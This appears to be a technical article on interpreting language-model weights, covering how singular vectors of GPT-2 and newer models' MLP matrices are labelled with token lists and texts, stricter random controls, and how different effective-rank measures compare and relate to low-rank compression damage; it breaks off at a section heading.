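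The dot product also favours tokens with long rows. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) found that the shortest rows in GPT-2 small belong to words like "for", "an" and "at", and the longest to odd strings such as "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate". These odd strings can therefore turn up in many unrelated labels. Dividing each row by its length fixes this, but the scores then no longer match the change in the model's output.

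### Other ways to label a direction

In the first layers the stream is still close to the token embeddings, so the embedding matrix gives better labels for input directions there. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so in these models the two labels differ only by the final gain. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices. For this reason, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), a study of single neurons, uses layers 4 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B but only layers 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the stream is closest to the unembedding.

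Another option is the pseudoinverse, which gives the token weights with the smallest sum of squares for which the weighted token vectors add up to exactly v. To compare it with the ordinary label, write the SVD of the unembedding as

W_U = S_1 t_1 a_1^T + S_2 t_2 a_2^T + …

where each a_i is a direction in the stream and each t_i is a pattern over tokens. The ordinary label uses the sum of S_i (a_i · v) t_i, and the pseudoinverse uses the sum of (a_i · v) t_i / S_i. The ordinary label therefore exaggerates whatever part of v lies along the unembedding's strong directions, while the pseudoinverse exaggerates the part along its weak ones.

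The pseudoinverse reconstructs v perfectly if one keeps every token, but people read only the top of the list. Using GPT-2 medium, Dar and colleagues measured how well they could recover the dot product of two random vectors from each vector's 1,000 largest token scores. The ordinary method, which multiplies by the transpose of the embedding matrix, scored 0.83, and the pseudoinverse scored 0.10. The transpose also did better on the short lists that people read, although its quality fell as the lists grew.

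Millidge and Black, whose 2022 experiments supply most of the evidence on MLP singular vectors, found the opposite when they converted words to directions, a task for which the pseudoinverse worked significantly better. But when they converted a singular vector to its top tokens and those tokens back to a vector, the result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original. That accounts for about a quarter of the original vector's squared length, so even a good token list leaves most of the direction undescribed.

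For middle layers, the tuned lens provides a trained correction. It learns a matrix and a constant vector for each layer so that the residual stream there better predicts the model's final output. Multiplying v by the layer's matrix before applying the unembedding gives a label that accounts for what later layers usually do to the stream. This method requires training data, and it still describes a direction only by the next tokens that direction predicts.

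One can also add v to the stream, run the rest of the model and record which token scores change. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) does this on 32 random prompts and averages the changes. This method suits output directions in early layers because it takes into account how later layers process the added vector.

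A more general method for input directions is to run the model on a large body of text, take the dot product of v with the normalised stream vector at every token, and read the passages where the result is highest and lowest. This can reveal a direction for quotation marks or French text even when a list of tokens would not. But it needs data, and the label may depend on the text used.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels based on texts with labels based on tokens, for MLP neurons and sparse autoencoder features. To test a label on the input side, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. To test it on the output side, they amplified the feature while the model under study generated text, and a judge model had to pick which of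 three sets of text matched the label.

For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, text-based descriptions passed the input test 85.6% of the time and token-based descriptions passed 71.2% of the time. An unrelated description would pass about half the time, so the token-based descriptions achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance. Token-based descriptions usually did better on the output test. For features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, they passed 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for text-based descriptions and one in three by chance. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best descriptions.

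What a feature responds to can differ greatly from what it promotes. In one example, a feature responded to sentences about business competition and promoted words to do with war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", so either label alone would have been misleading. These tests cover neurons and autoencoder features, but the same approach should work for singular vectors, using texts to interpret input directions and tokens to interpret output directions.

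Single tokens also describe directions crudely. Gentile and colleagues instead describe each singular vector from CLIP's attention heads as a weighted sum of a few phrases. One direction in layer 22 is a mixture of "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and two similar phrases, with weights between 0.14 and 0.19. Unlike a ranked list of tokens, the weights show how much each phrase contributes. This method relies on CLIP having been trained to place phrases and images in a common space, and a language model has no equally convenient vector for each phrase.

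### Labelling GPT-2's singular vectors

Millidge and Black first looked at the token lists for single neurons and thought that most of them mixed unrelated subjects. They found the singular vectors much better, and judged about 70 to 80% of the top 50 in the later layers of GPT-2 medium to be highly interpretable.

To quantify this, they labelled the first 40 input directions in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 W_in matrices by hand, 960 directions in about six hours, or roughly three a minute. They then used GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large. They gave GPT-3 each direction's token list and asked it to name a theme or state that there was none, then used a second prompt to check whether the proposed theme fitted the words.

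| | By hand | By GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small, medium and large |
| Matrices | W_in | W_in and W_out |
| Directions per matrix | 40 | 30 |
| Counted as interpretable | about 70–80% of the tokens fit one theme | GPT-3 named a theme and the second prompt accepted it |
| Change with depth | nearly steady rise | noisy rise, often from 40–50% to 80–90% |
| Change with rank | low at first, highest in the middle, then falling | flat at about 70–80% |

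Typical input directions had lists about politics or online businesses. In the early layers, fewer directions had a clear theme, and more concerned grammar or spelling, such as adverbs ending in "-ly", pronouns, numbers or fragments of words. Other early directions had only a loose association, such as words common in sports articles. Interpretability rose steadily with depth, except in the output directions of GPT-2 medium, where it peaked in the middle layers. Across all three models, neither W_in nor W_out had clearly more interpretable directions.

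The first singular vector usually had no theme. The tokens at its two ends were the most frequent and the least frequent ones, or strange punctuation. For later vectors, the two ends often had separate themes, which were usually related and sometimes opposite. In the clearest case, from an attention head in layer 22, one direction had words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. Millidge and Black suggest that two such meanings can share a direction with little interference because they rarely occur together.

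MLP directions remained interpretable further down the ranking than those of attention heads, which have a rank of only 64 in GPT-2 medium. But by about the hundredth direction, the token lists for most MLP directions looked meaningless. Since GPT-2 medium has 1,024 input directions per layer, this would leave roughly 90% of them without a label. The remaining directions may carry little meaning, or they may have meaning that token lists cannot show.

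### Weak points in the labels

The human labels became less favourable as rank approached the fortieth direction, while GPT-3's stayed flat through the thirtieth. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency. The difference in range can explain at most part of it, because the human labels were also less favourable for the first direction, which both methods covered.

The prompt is a likely reason for the disagreement about the first direction. Its opening example was a list of commas, brackets and words such as "the", "and" and "of", with the answer that most of these words are prepositions. The human labellers counted such lists of frequent tokens as uninterpretable, whereas the example in effect instructed GPT-3 to treat them as interpretable.

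GPT-3 also had a general bias towards finding meaning. It produced explanations for lists that clearly had no meaning when the prompt contained too many positive examples, and labelled every list meaningless when it contained too many negative ones. Millidge and Black used mostly negative examples and added the second prompt to counter this bias, but thought that some of it remained. They had no correct answers to calibrate against, and sometimes preferred GPT-3's answer to their own. The figure of 70 to 80% therefore depends a good deal on how they wrote the prompt.

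The claim that meaning fades by the hundredth direction has less evidence behind it than the other findings. Neither set of labels goes past the fortieth direction, so the claim is an impression from browsing. The cost of querying GPT-3 limited the automatic labels to the first 30.

The rise with depth has two possible explanations. Later directions may be more meaningful, or the labels may improve only because the unembedding describes the stream better in later layers. Molina found the same trend in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, with no interpretable heads in the first layer, one of twelve in the sixth and nine of twelve in the last. This independently confirms the pattern, but it also relies on token labels, so it can't separate the two explanations. Labels from high-scoring texts could, because they don't depend on the unembedding.

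Millidge and Black describe taking the SVD of the weight matrix directly, without folding in the gain of the normalisation layer. Folding the gain into W_in can reorder and rotate its singular vectors, so some of the labelled directions may not be the ones the layer responds to most strongly.

### Why random Gaussian directions are too easy to beat

To rule out chance, Millidge and Black applied the same procedure to matrices of random Gaussian numbers and found no themes. The singular vectors of such a matrix point in uniformly random directions, so the comparison shows only that the MLP's directions aren't uniformly random. That is a much weaker claim than that the MLP's weights are organised by meaning.

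Even an arbitrary direction can have a clean label, as an example with a residual stream of width 3 shows. Suppose the unembedding rows of three animal words are close to (3, 0, 0), those of three weekdays are close to (0, 3, 0), and the words within each group differ slightly along the third axis. Take an arbitrary direction in the plane of the first two axes, say 20 degrees from the first. The animals score about 2.8 along it and the weekdays about 1.0, so the top three words are all animals. Other directions in that plane also put one group on top, unless they are near the diagonal between the groups. A direction along the third axis ranks the words by their small differences and mixes animals with weekdays.

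In this example, a direction gets a good label merely by lying in the plane where the unembedding is strong, but uniformly random directions in a real model rarely lie in the equivalent subspace. If 50 of 1,024 dimensions carried most of the unembedding's structure, a random direction would have about 5% of its squared length in those 50 dimensions.

Training is likely to align an MLP's output directions with the unembedding's strong directions. The error signal reaches the residual stream through the unembedding, as a weighted sum of token rows. Each update to the last layer's W_out therefore adds combinations of these rows to its columns, up to the effect of the final normalisation. Even if the combinations had no thematic order, they would favour the unembedding's strong directions, and the resulting labels could look coherent.

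### What the unembedding contains without any MLP

One can check directly how much structure the unembedding has on its own. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) takes the SVD of this matrix, often called lm_head in model code, in three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each of the first 30 singular vectors, Miyashita listed the top 20 tokens and measured their coherence as the average cosine similarity between their rows in the matrix.

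| Model | First two singular values | Average coherence | Examples of token lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.8 and 11.4 | 0.14 | software terms; capitalised status words; plural nouns |
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.7 and 107.2 | 0.39 | English in old spelling; French plural adjectives; adverbs of judgement |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.4 and 22.9 | 0.25 | Korean characters; mixtures of unrelated languages |

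Many of these lists would pass Millidge and Black's test, although they were made without any MLP weights. The ninth direction in GPT-OSS-120B has "Instances", "Arguments", "Dependencies" and "Errors", and the sixteenth has "pizzas", "cups", "cafes" and "tacos". The fifteenth in Gemma-2-2B has "ironically", "obviously", "needlessly" and "inevitably". The first direction in GPT-OSS-120B consists of punctuation and words like "and", "the" and "to", much like the first MLP directions in GPT-2. SVD is good at finding themes wherever words have similar patterns of use, and researchers in information retrieval have long used it to extract topics from tables of word counts.

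The singular values also show how much a few unembedding directions can dominate a label. Suppose an MLP direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B has a component of 0.5 along the unembedding's second direction and only 0.1 along its first. The component along the first still contributes more to the token scores, 13.5 against 11.4, so the label would mostly describe a part of the MLP direction that makes up 1% of its squared length.

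Miyashita's conclusions need more caution than the lists. The top tokens for Gemma's first direction include "myfelf", "itfelf" and "Monfieur", which come from printing that used a long s resembling an f. Miyashita infers that Google's training data contained a large amount of old printed text. A simpler possible explanation is that these spellings are at the top because they were rare. Token rows with a common part add up to a large singular value, as neurons that read the same direction do, and a common part of length 0.81 in Gemma's 256,000 rows would be enough for the value of 410. Tokens that rarely appeared in training may have moved little from that common part, which would put them at the top of the list and make them very similar to one another.

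Subtracting the average row from W_U would test this. It shifts all token scores by the same amount, so it doesn't change the model's predictions or the order of tokens in any label, but it does remove the common part from the SVD.

The coherence measure has problems too. The GPT-OSS list of software terms scores only 0.19, while Korean characters with no common meaning score above 0.6 in Qwen. Miyashita acknowledges that the measure doesn't distinguish similar meaning from similar script. Some values also differ between the main text and the appendix. For example, GPT-OSS's first direction scores 0.30 in one place and 0.41 in the other. The code uses only the positive end of each vector, although the sign is arbitrary, so it leaves out half of the possible lists.

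The three models differ in how much structure comes from the unembedding alone. Most of Qwen's remaining lists, for example, mixed unrelated languages and subjects. A control therefore has to use the unembedding of the model under study.

### A stricter control

A fair control should be as close to the unembedding's strong directions as the MLP directions are. The simplest version draws random directions from the span of the first k right singular vectors of W_U, for several values of k. A more exact version matches each MLP direction v separately:

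1. Fold the final gain into W_U, subtract the average row, and take the SVD to get the directions a_1, a_2 and so on.
2. Compute the components c_i = a_i · v.
3. Flip the sign of each component at random and add up the c_i a_i again to get a control direction.
4. Label v and the control in the same way, and mix the lists so that the labeller can't tell which is which.

The control direction has the same squared length along every a_i as v does, so its token scores have the same overall spread. If v lies almost entirely along one a_i, the control is nearly v or −v and gets the same pair of lists. This is correct, since the label then comes from the unembedding. If v combines many of the a_i in a particular way to pick out, say, legal terms, random signs will usually destroy the combination. The MLP's contribution is the rate of interpretable lists for its directions minus the rate for the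 controls. If 75% of MLP directions and 60% of controls passed, the MLP would account for 15 percentage points, even if only 5% of uniformly random directions passed.

Another useful check is to rotate the top 30 or so singular vectors randomly among themselves and label the resulting directions. These span the same subspace, so they test whether the individual singular vectors are special. If the rotated lists look just as good, the labels describe the subspace the layer uses but don't support the particular axes SVD returns within it. This check matters most where singular values are close together, because the axes are unstable there.

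### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have published a study directly repeating Millidge and Black's labelling on the MLP weights of a current open model, with or without these controls. The closest recent evidence is about single neurons. In both Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers. They measured the kurtosis of each direction's token scores instead of relying on human or GPT-3 judgement. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the scores after shifting and scaling them to mean 0 and variance 1. It equals 3 for a bell curve and is larger when a few tokens have extreme scores.

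Kurtosis seems to track meaning. Other researchers had previously identified neurons in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B that each promote a single concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2, and 95% in OLMo. Kurtosis rose sharply early in the training of a later OLMo model and became concentrated in the middle and final layers, which fits the trend with depth in GPT-2.

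One study searched near each neuron's weight vector for directions with high kurtosis and described them using both top tokens and high-scoring texts. In layer 18 of Llama, 71% of the descriptions correctly predicted what would activate the neuron, compared with 25% for a random baseline. In layer 4 of Gemma, the figures were 46% and 17%. Token structure in the weights therefore helps show what current models respond to, more so in later layers. But a simpler method, which repeatedly took the top tokens from a neuron's own token scores and then masked them, did no better than chance in Gemma 2, so raw token lists may be unreliable for interpreting input weights.

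Kurtosis needs no labeller, so it would be an easy way to compare all of a layer's singular vectors with matched controls. But one badly trained token with an unusually long row can raise kurtosis more than a whole group of related tokens. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single token 50 standard deviations from the mean gives a kurtosis of about 128, while twenty related tokens at 10 standard deviations give only about 7. Avrahamy and colleagues had to mask these badly trained tokens before their search. For singular vectors, it would be safer to remove them from both the MLP directions and the controls, then report kurtosis alongside the token lists.

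## Computing effective rank

Several formulas reduce a matrix's singular values to one number, and more than one of them is called "effective rank". Their results for the same matrix can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Why algebraic rank is uninformative

The algebraic rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. For a trained MLP matrix, it is nearly always d, the largest possible value, because training starts from random weights, which have full rank, and ordinary training steps almost never bring a singular value to exactly zero. Mokhtari, Haddadi and Rezaii (2026), in *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling*, set algebraic rank aside because noise alone can give a weight matrix full rank. A rank of d − 1 in a folded W_in comes only from the centring step for LayerNorm.

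Algebraic rank can also jump when a matrix barely changes. The diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0 has rank 1, while the one with entries 1 and 0.0001 has rank 2, even though the two map any given input to nearly the same output. Counting only the singular values above some threshold avoids this jump, but the count then depends on the threshold.

The usual alternatives take the sizes of the singular values into account. Del Giudice (2020), who applies such measures to personality psychology data, explains each one as the number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the actual dimensions, whose variances are unequal.

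### One spectrum, several answers

The standard definition comes from signal processing. In 2007, Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank that varies continuously, so that numerical optimisation could minimise it. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives shares p_i that add up to 1, and take the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

effective rank = exp( −Σ p_i log p_i ), with p_i = s_i / Σ s_j

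Suppose a matrix has singular values (8, 4, 2, 1, 1). They add up to 16, so their shares of the total are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The entropy of these shares is 1.30, and the effective rank is e^1.30, or 3.67.

The other measures use each squared singular value's share of the total, q_i = s_i² / Σ s_j². For this matrix the shares are 64/86, 16/86, 4/86, 1/86 and 1/86. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, q_i is the fraction of the output's variance that comes from step i. The last column of the table below gives the result after setting the two smallest singular values to zero, which removes only 2.3% of the sum of squares.

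| Measure | Formula | (8, 4, 2, 1, 1) | (8, 4, 2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | number of nonzero s_i | 5 | 3 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ p_i log p_i) | 3.67 | 2.60 |
| Effective rank on squared values | exp(−Σ q_i log q_i) | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ q_i² | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| Stable rank | 1 / (largest q_i) | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Directions for 90% of the squared sum | smallest k with q_1 + … + q_k ≥ 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
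| Directions for 99% of the squared sum | the same with 0.99 | 5 | 3 |

The formulas for participation ratio and stable rank are the usual ones rewritten in terms of the shares. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) gives another form of the participation ratio, the algebraic rank divided by 1 + c², where c is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation over the mean) of the nonzero squared singular values. The participation ratio therefore equals the rank when these values are all equal and falls as they become more uneven.

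The middle rows of the table belong to one family. Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, points out that the last three of them are exponentials of Rényi entropies, a generalisation of Shannon's with an adjustable order a:

N_a = (Σ q_i^a)^(1/(1−a))

As the order a approaches 1, this becomes the entropy measure on squared values. Order 2 gives the participation ratio, infinite order gives stable rank, and order 0 gives algebraic rank. A higher order puts more weight on the largest singular values, so the result never increases with the order. The entropy measure on unsquared values is always at least as large as the one on squared values, because squaring makes the shares more unequal. From largest to smallest, the five measures are therefore always algebraic rank, the entropy measure on unsquared values, the entropy measure on squared values, the participation ratio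 and stable rank. They are equal only if all the nonzero singular values are equal.

The last two rows instead give the rank an approximation needs to reach a chosen accuracy. Keeping 99% of the sum of squared singular values leaves a Frobenius error of 10% of the matrix's norm, and keeping 90% leaves an error of about 32%. With 100 equal singular values, the 90% count is 90 and the 99% count is 99, while every other measure gives 100.

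Papers use the name "effective rank" for different quantities. *Differential Functionalism* uses it for the participation ratio. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) attributes the entropy measure to Roy and Vetterli but applies it to eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are squared singular values of the data, so the result corresponds to the version of the measure that uses squared singular values. Mokhtari and colleagues print the entropy without the exponential. Four papers could report effective ranks of 3.67, 2.18, 1.69 and 1.30 for the same five singular values, each following a published definition, so a reported effective rank can't be interpreted without its definition.

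### Outliers and long tails

Stable rank depends heavily on the largest singular value. Suppose a matrix has 1,024 singular values, all equal to 1 except for the first:

| Measure | First value 1 | First value 10 | First value 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 1,024 | 1,010 | 956 |
| Effective rank on squared values | 1,024 | 745 | 80 |
| Participation ratio | 1,024 | 114 | 4.6 |
| Stable rank | 1,024 | 11.2 | 2.1 |
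| Directions for 90% | 922 | 912 | 832 |

The matrix in the last column has one strong direction and 1,023 weaker ones of equal strength, but its stable rank of 2.1 might suggest that only two directions are worth studying. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) uses effective rank rather than stable rank because stable rank can stay near 1 when one singular value dominates many active directions.

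A small component shared by all the neurons in an MLP can easily produce such outliers. In the earlier example, where the neurons' input vectors have length 1 and their mean has length 0.1, the first direction accounts for at least 1% of the sum of squared singular values. The stable rank then can't exceed 100, whatever the other singular values are. Recomputing it without the first singular value shows whether one direction is making it low. If the first value is 30, removing it raises the stable rank from 2.1 to 1,023.

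Effective rank has the opposite weakness, because in a wide matrix a long tail of weak directions can account for much of it. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 1,023 singular values of 0.001 is almost exactly rank one, since the small values hold about 0.1% of the squared sum. The measures on squared values are all between 1.00 and 1.02. But the effective rank is about 67, because the small values add up to 1.02 before squaring, slightly more than the large one.

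Roy and Vetterli's justification, which is relevant to the choice between the two entropy measures, relies on L. L. Campbell's 1960 result about random vectors whose variance along direction i is s_i. For the five-value spectrum, the product of R independent such vectors has 5^R coefficients. As R grows, roughly the largest 3.67^R of them are enough for the relative error to approach zero, which gives 3.67 significant dimensions per vector.

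However, a layer that receives inputs with variance 1 in every direction produces outputs with variance s_i² along direction i. Applying Campbell's result to these outputs gives 2.18, the effective rank computed from squared singular values. The squared version is therefore better justified for measuring how many dimensions a matrix's output occupies, though work on weights usually uses the unsquared version. It is probably best to report both, with stable rank as a check for outliers.

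### What changes the number and what doesn't

Roy and Vetterli prove that effective rank stays the same when a matrix is transposed, multiplied by a nonzero constant or rotated on either side, so it doesn't matter whether a library stores W_in or its transpose. But effective rank also can't distinguish a layer that writes strongly from one whose singular values are all a tenth as large.

Folding in the normalisation gain multiplies individual columns by different constants, which changes the effective rank. In the layer with three neurons from earlier, the raw singular values are 4.24 and 1, and the effective rank is 1.63. With a gain of (0.2, 2), the singular values become 0.85 and 2, and the effective rank rises to 1.84. With a gain of (2, 0.2), they become 8.49 and 0.2, and it falls to 1.12. The algebraic rank is 2 in all three cases. Effective ranks of raw and folded matrices therefore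 aren't comparable, and the folded matrix is the one to measure. Appending the bias or leaving in the all-ones direction can also change the result.

Scaling up a ReLU neuron's input weights and scaling down its output weights to compensate also changes the effective rank, although the layer still computes the same function. Applying the earlier factor of 10 to neuron 3 raises the effective rank of W_in from 1.63 to 1.84. Small differences in effective rank between layers may therefore reflect how training divided the scale of each neuron between its input and output weights.

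### Comparing matrices of different shapes

None of these measures can exceed the smaller dimension of the matrix. *BenchScope* (2026), which applies the participation ratio to tables of AI benchmark results, gives the extreme example of a 3 by 3,098 table, which can't score above 3. A low score may therefore reflect the table's shape more than its contents.

W_in and W_out in the same layer both have at most d nonzero singular values, so their effective ranks can be compared directly. To compare models of different widths, the usual method is to divide the effective rank by the matrix's smaller dimension, which is d for MLP matrices. An effective rank of 600 in a stream of width 1,024 is 59% of the maximum, while 900 in a stream of width 2,048 is only 44%. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) do the same for MLP activations in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern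 Large Language Models*, dividing by the length of the activation vector, and find lower ratios in larger models. For an attention head's combined value and output matrix, the divisor should be the width of the head, since that limits the matrix's rank.

Effective rank divided by the smaller dimension still depends on the matrix's shape. The ratio varies with d_ff/d even for random matrices, so a percentage should be compared with that of a random matrix of the same shape.

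Any average over several matrices should also come with its weighting. Andriianov and colleagues weight each matrix by its smaller dimension, while Xu, whose compression study is discussed below, weights each by its number of entries. Suppose a layer of width 1,024 has four square attention matrices with an effective rank of 400 and two MLP matrices, each four times as large, with an effective rank of 800. The average is 533 by the first method and 667 by the second. For MLP matrices alone, the two methods agree within a model because the matrices all have the same shape up to transposition.

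### Computing the spectrum cheaply

Effective rank depends only on the singular values, so computing it doesn't require a full SVD. It can be computed from the eigenvalues of the d by d Gram matrix G = W^T W, which are the squared singular values.

```
W = W_in after folding, in 64-bit precision   # for W_out, use its transpose
G = transpose(W) @ W                          # d by d
e = eigenvalues of G, with tiny negative values set to 0
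s = sqrt(e)
p = s / sum(s)
q = e / sum(e)

effective_rank         = exp(-sum(p * log(p)))   # count 0 * log(0) as 0
effective_rank_squared = exp(-sum(q * log(q)))
participation_ratio    = 1 / sum(q * q)
stable_rank            = 1 / max(q)
```

The entropy measures need all of G's eigenvalues, but the participation ratio and stable rank don't, as Li's formulas show. The participation ratio is the square of G's trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by the sum of the squares of all G's entries. In the layer with three neurons, G is diagonal with entries 18 and 1, so the ratio is 19² / (18² + 1²), or 1.11. Stable rank is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, which one can find by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by G and rescaling it.

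The high precision matters because forming G squares the singular values. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors are roughly a ten-millionth of the largest eigenvalue, so after the square root, singular values below about 0.0003 of the largest are mostly noise. A thousand spurious values of that size add up to 0.3 times the largest one, enough to distort the effective rank of a matrix whose singular values fall off quickly. In 64-bit arithmetic, the noise threshold is about a hundred-millionth of the largest singular value, which is negligible. Measures based on squared singular values are barely affected at either precision.

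### Predicting damage from compression

Low-rank compression is a practical test of these measures. It replaces a weight matrix with two thin ones whose product has rank k, so the model stores k(d_ff + d) numbers instead of d_ff × d. If d_ff is 4d, this saves space only when k is below 0.8d, and halving the storage requires k = 0.4d. Reducing the rank to k should lose less of a matrix with a steep spectrum than of one with a flat spectrum.

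In April 2026, Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, tested whether the spectrum predicts how much a model suffers. The models came from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the Gemma3 family, with 270 million to 27 billion. Xu compressed their attention matrices, their MLP matrices or both, by four methods:

- plain SVD, which keeps the first k terms;
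- ASVD, which first scales each input coordinate by its typical size on real text, and decides how much to cut from each layer by measuring the damage to the model's predictions;
- a variant of ASVD that uses stable rank to decide how much to cut from each layer;
- SVD-LLM, which cuts first and then adjusts the remaining factors to reproduce the layer's outputs on sample text.

Xu then fitted 42 simple formulas, and others found by automated search, to the results on six multiple-choice and reasoning benchmarks. The possible inputs included the share of parameters kept, the model's size and the average stable rank or effective rank. To score a formula, Xu left out one compressed model at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, predicted the missing result, and correlated the predictions with the actual results.

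| Method | Best formula, MLPs only | Best formula using stable rank | Best formula using effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| ASVD | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| ASVD with stable rank | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| SVD-LLM | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The last two columns give the best result across all layer choices, not just MLPs. Stable rank had the highest average, 0.73, compared with 0.53 for effective rank. The two measures scored almost the same for both versions of ASVD, and when Xu pooled all the layer types, the best formulas for ASVD used effective rank. Predictions of perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text, were less reliable. For MLP compression, the best correlations were 0.74 with SVD-LLM and 0.58 with ASVD, but close to zero with the other two methods.

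This is fairly weak evidence for stable rank. Most combinations of method and layer type had only 16 data points. A correlation between 16 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the best of 42 formulas could correlate fairly well by chance, although a correlation of 0.84 would be unlikely. Xu gives no confidence intervals and acknowledges not checking whether the formulas do better than a linear function of the share of parameters kept. Formulas containing that share averaged 0.72, almost the same as stable rank, partly because the best formulas often contained both.

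The main formula also doesn't match Xu's explanation for it. Xu argues that a high stable rank makes a matrix harder to compress, but the formula predicts damage from the product of the share of parameters kept and the average stable rank. If keeping more parameters reduces the damage, the product needs a negative coefficient, so a higher stable rank also predicts less damage. Xu defines the first factor as the amount kept but sometimes describes it as the amount removed, which would resolve the contradiction.

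Model size may be part of the explanation. Xu averages the ranks without dividing by the width d, so larger models will tend to have higher averages. If larger models also tolerate compression better, the product could predict damage while depending little on the shape of the spectrum. Repeating the analysis with ranks divided by d would help separate the effect of model size from that of spectrum shape.

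Xu also offers a theoretical reason to prefer stable rank. The first k squared singular values sum to at most k times the largest, so a rank-k approximation loses at least 1 − k / (stable rank) of the total squared sum. For the five-value spectrum, this bound is 26% at k = 1, which is the exact loss. At k = 2 the bound is negative, while the true loss is 7%. The bound is therefore uninformative once k exceeds the stable rank, which at half the original storage happens whenever the stable rank is below 0.4d. Substituting effective rank into the formula doesn't give a valid bound, although Xu suggests that it behaves similarly. At k = 1 it would imply a loss of at least 73%, compared with the true 26%.

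Choosing where to cut a particular matrix is also a different task from predicting which models will degrade most. To choose the cut, Xu proposes keeping k terms, where k is the effective rank rounded up. In the five-value example, this keeps four terms and 98.8% of the sum of squares, whereas rounding up the stable rank keeps two terms and 93%. Andriianov and colleagues found that cutting at the effective rank preserved quality and cutting below it did sharp damage, but their model was trained with a penalty that pushes small singular values towards zero.

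## Judging a trained layer's spectrum against a random matrix

A layer's effective rank means little until one compares it with that of a random matrix of the same shape. For example, an effective rank of 900 in a stream of width 1,024 doesn't show that the layer uses nearly every direction, because a random matrix of that shape has an effective rank of about 990.

### The spectrum of random weights

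The standard recipe for GPT-2 draws each starting weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. In 1967 Marchenko and Pastur derived how the singular values of a large random matrix spread out. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, nearly all the singular values of a d_ff by d matrix lie between

σ(√d_ff − √d) and σ(√d_ff + √d)

With d_ff = 4d, these edges are σ√d and 3σ√d, so the largest singular value is about three times the smallest. For GPT2-medium, where √d is 32, they are 0.64 and 1.92. In units of σ√d, the density of singular values between the edges is

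P(s) = √((9 − s²)(s² − 1)) / (π s)

The density peaks at √3, about 1.73, and falls to zero at both edges. For matrices of other shapes, the squares of the two edges replace 9 and 1.

The range is narrow because the columns of W_in are nearly orthogonal. Each column has length close to σ√d_ff, which is 2 in these units. If the columns were exactly orthogonal, every singular value would equal that length. The overlap between any two random columns is tiny, but the overlaps among 1,024 of them add up in some directions and cancel in others, which spreads the singular values from 1 to 3.

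The participation ratio and stable rank can be calculated from simple averages and the largest singular value, which is 3 in these units. The squared entries of W_in add up to about d × d_ff × σ², so the average squared singular value is d_ff σ², or 4. The fourth powers of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries of W^T W. That matrix has d diagonal entries close to d_ff σ² and about d² off-diagonal entries whose squares average d_ff σ⁴, so the average fourth power is 16 + 4 = 20. The participation ratio is therefore d × 4² / 20 = 0.80d, and the stable rank is 4d / 3² = 0.44d. The two entropy measures require integrating over the density. The table gives each measure as a share of d, and its last column gives the values for a stream of width 1,024.

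| Measure | d_ff = d | d_ff = 8d/3 | d_ff = 4d | d_ff = 4d, d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 990 |
| Effective rank on squared values | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 904 |
| Participation ratio | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 819 |
| Stable rank | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 455 |

An untrained layer has learned no features, yet its effective rank is nearly the highest possible, so a high effective rank is not evidence that a layer reads or writes many features. The effective rank of a random matrix also depends on its shape, so a value of 0.85d is below the random value for an ordinary MLP matrix but above it for a square attention matrix.

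### What agreement with the baseline can hide

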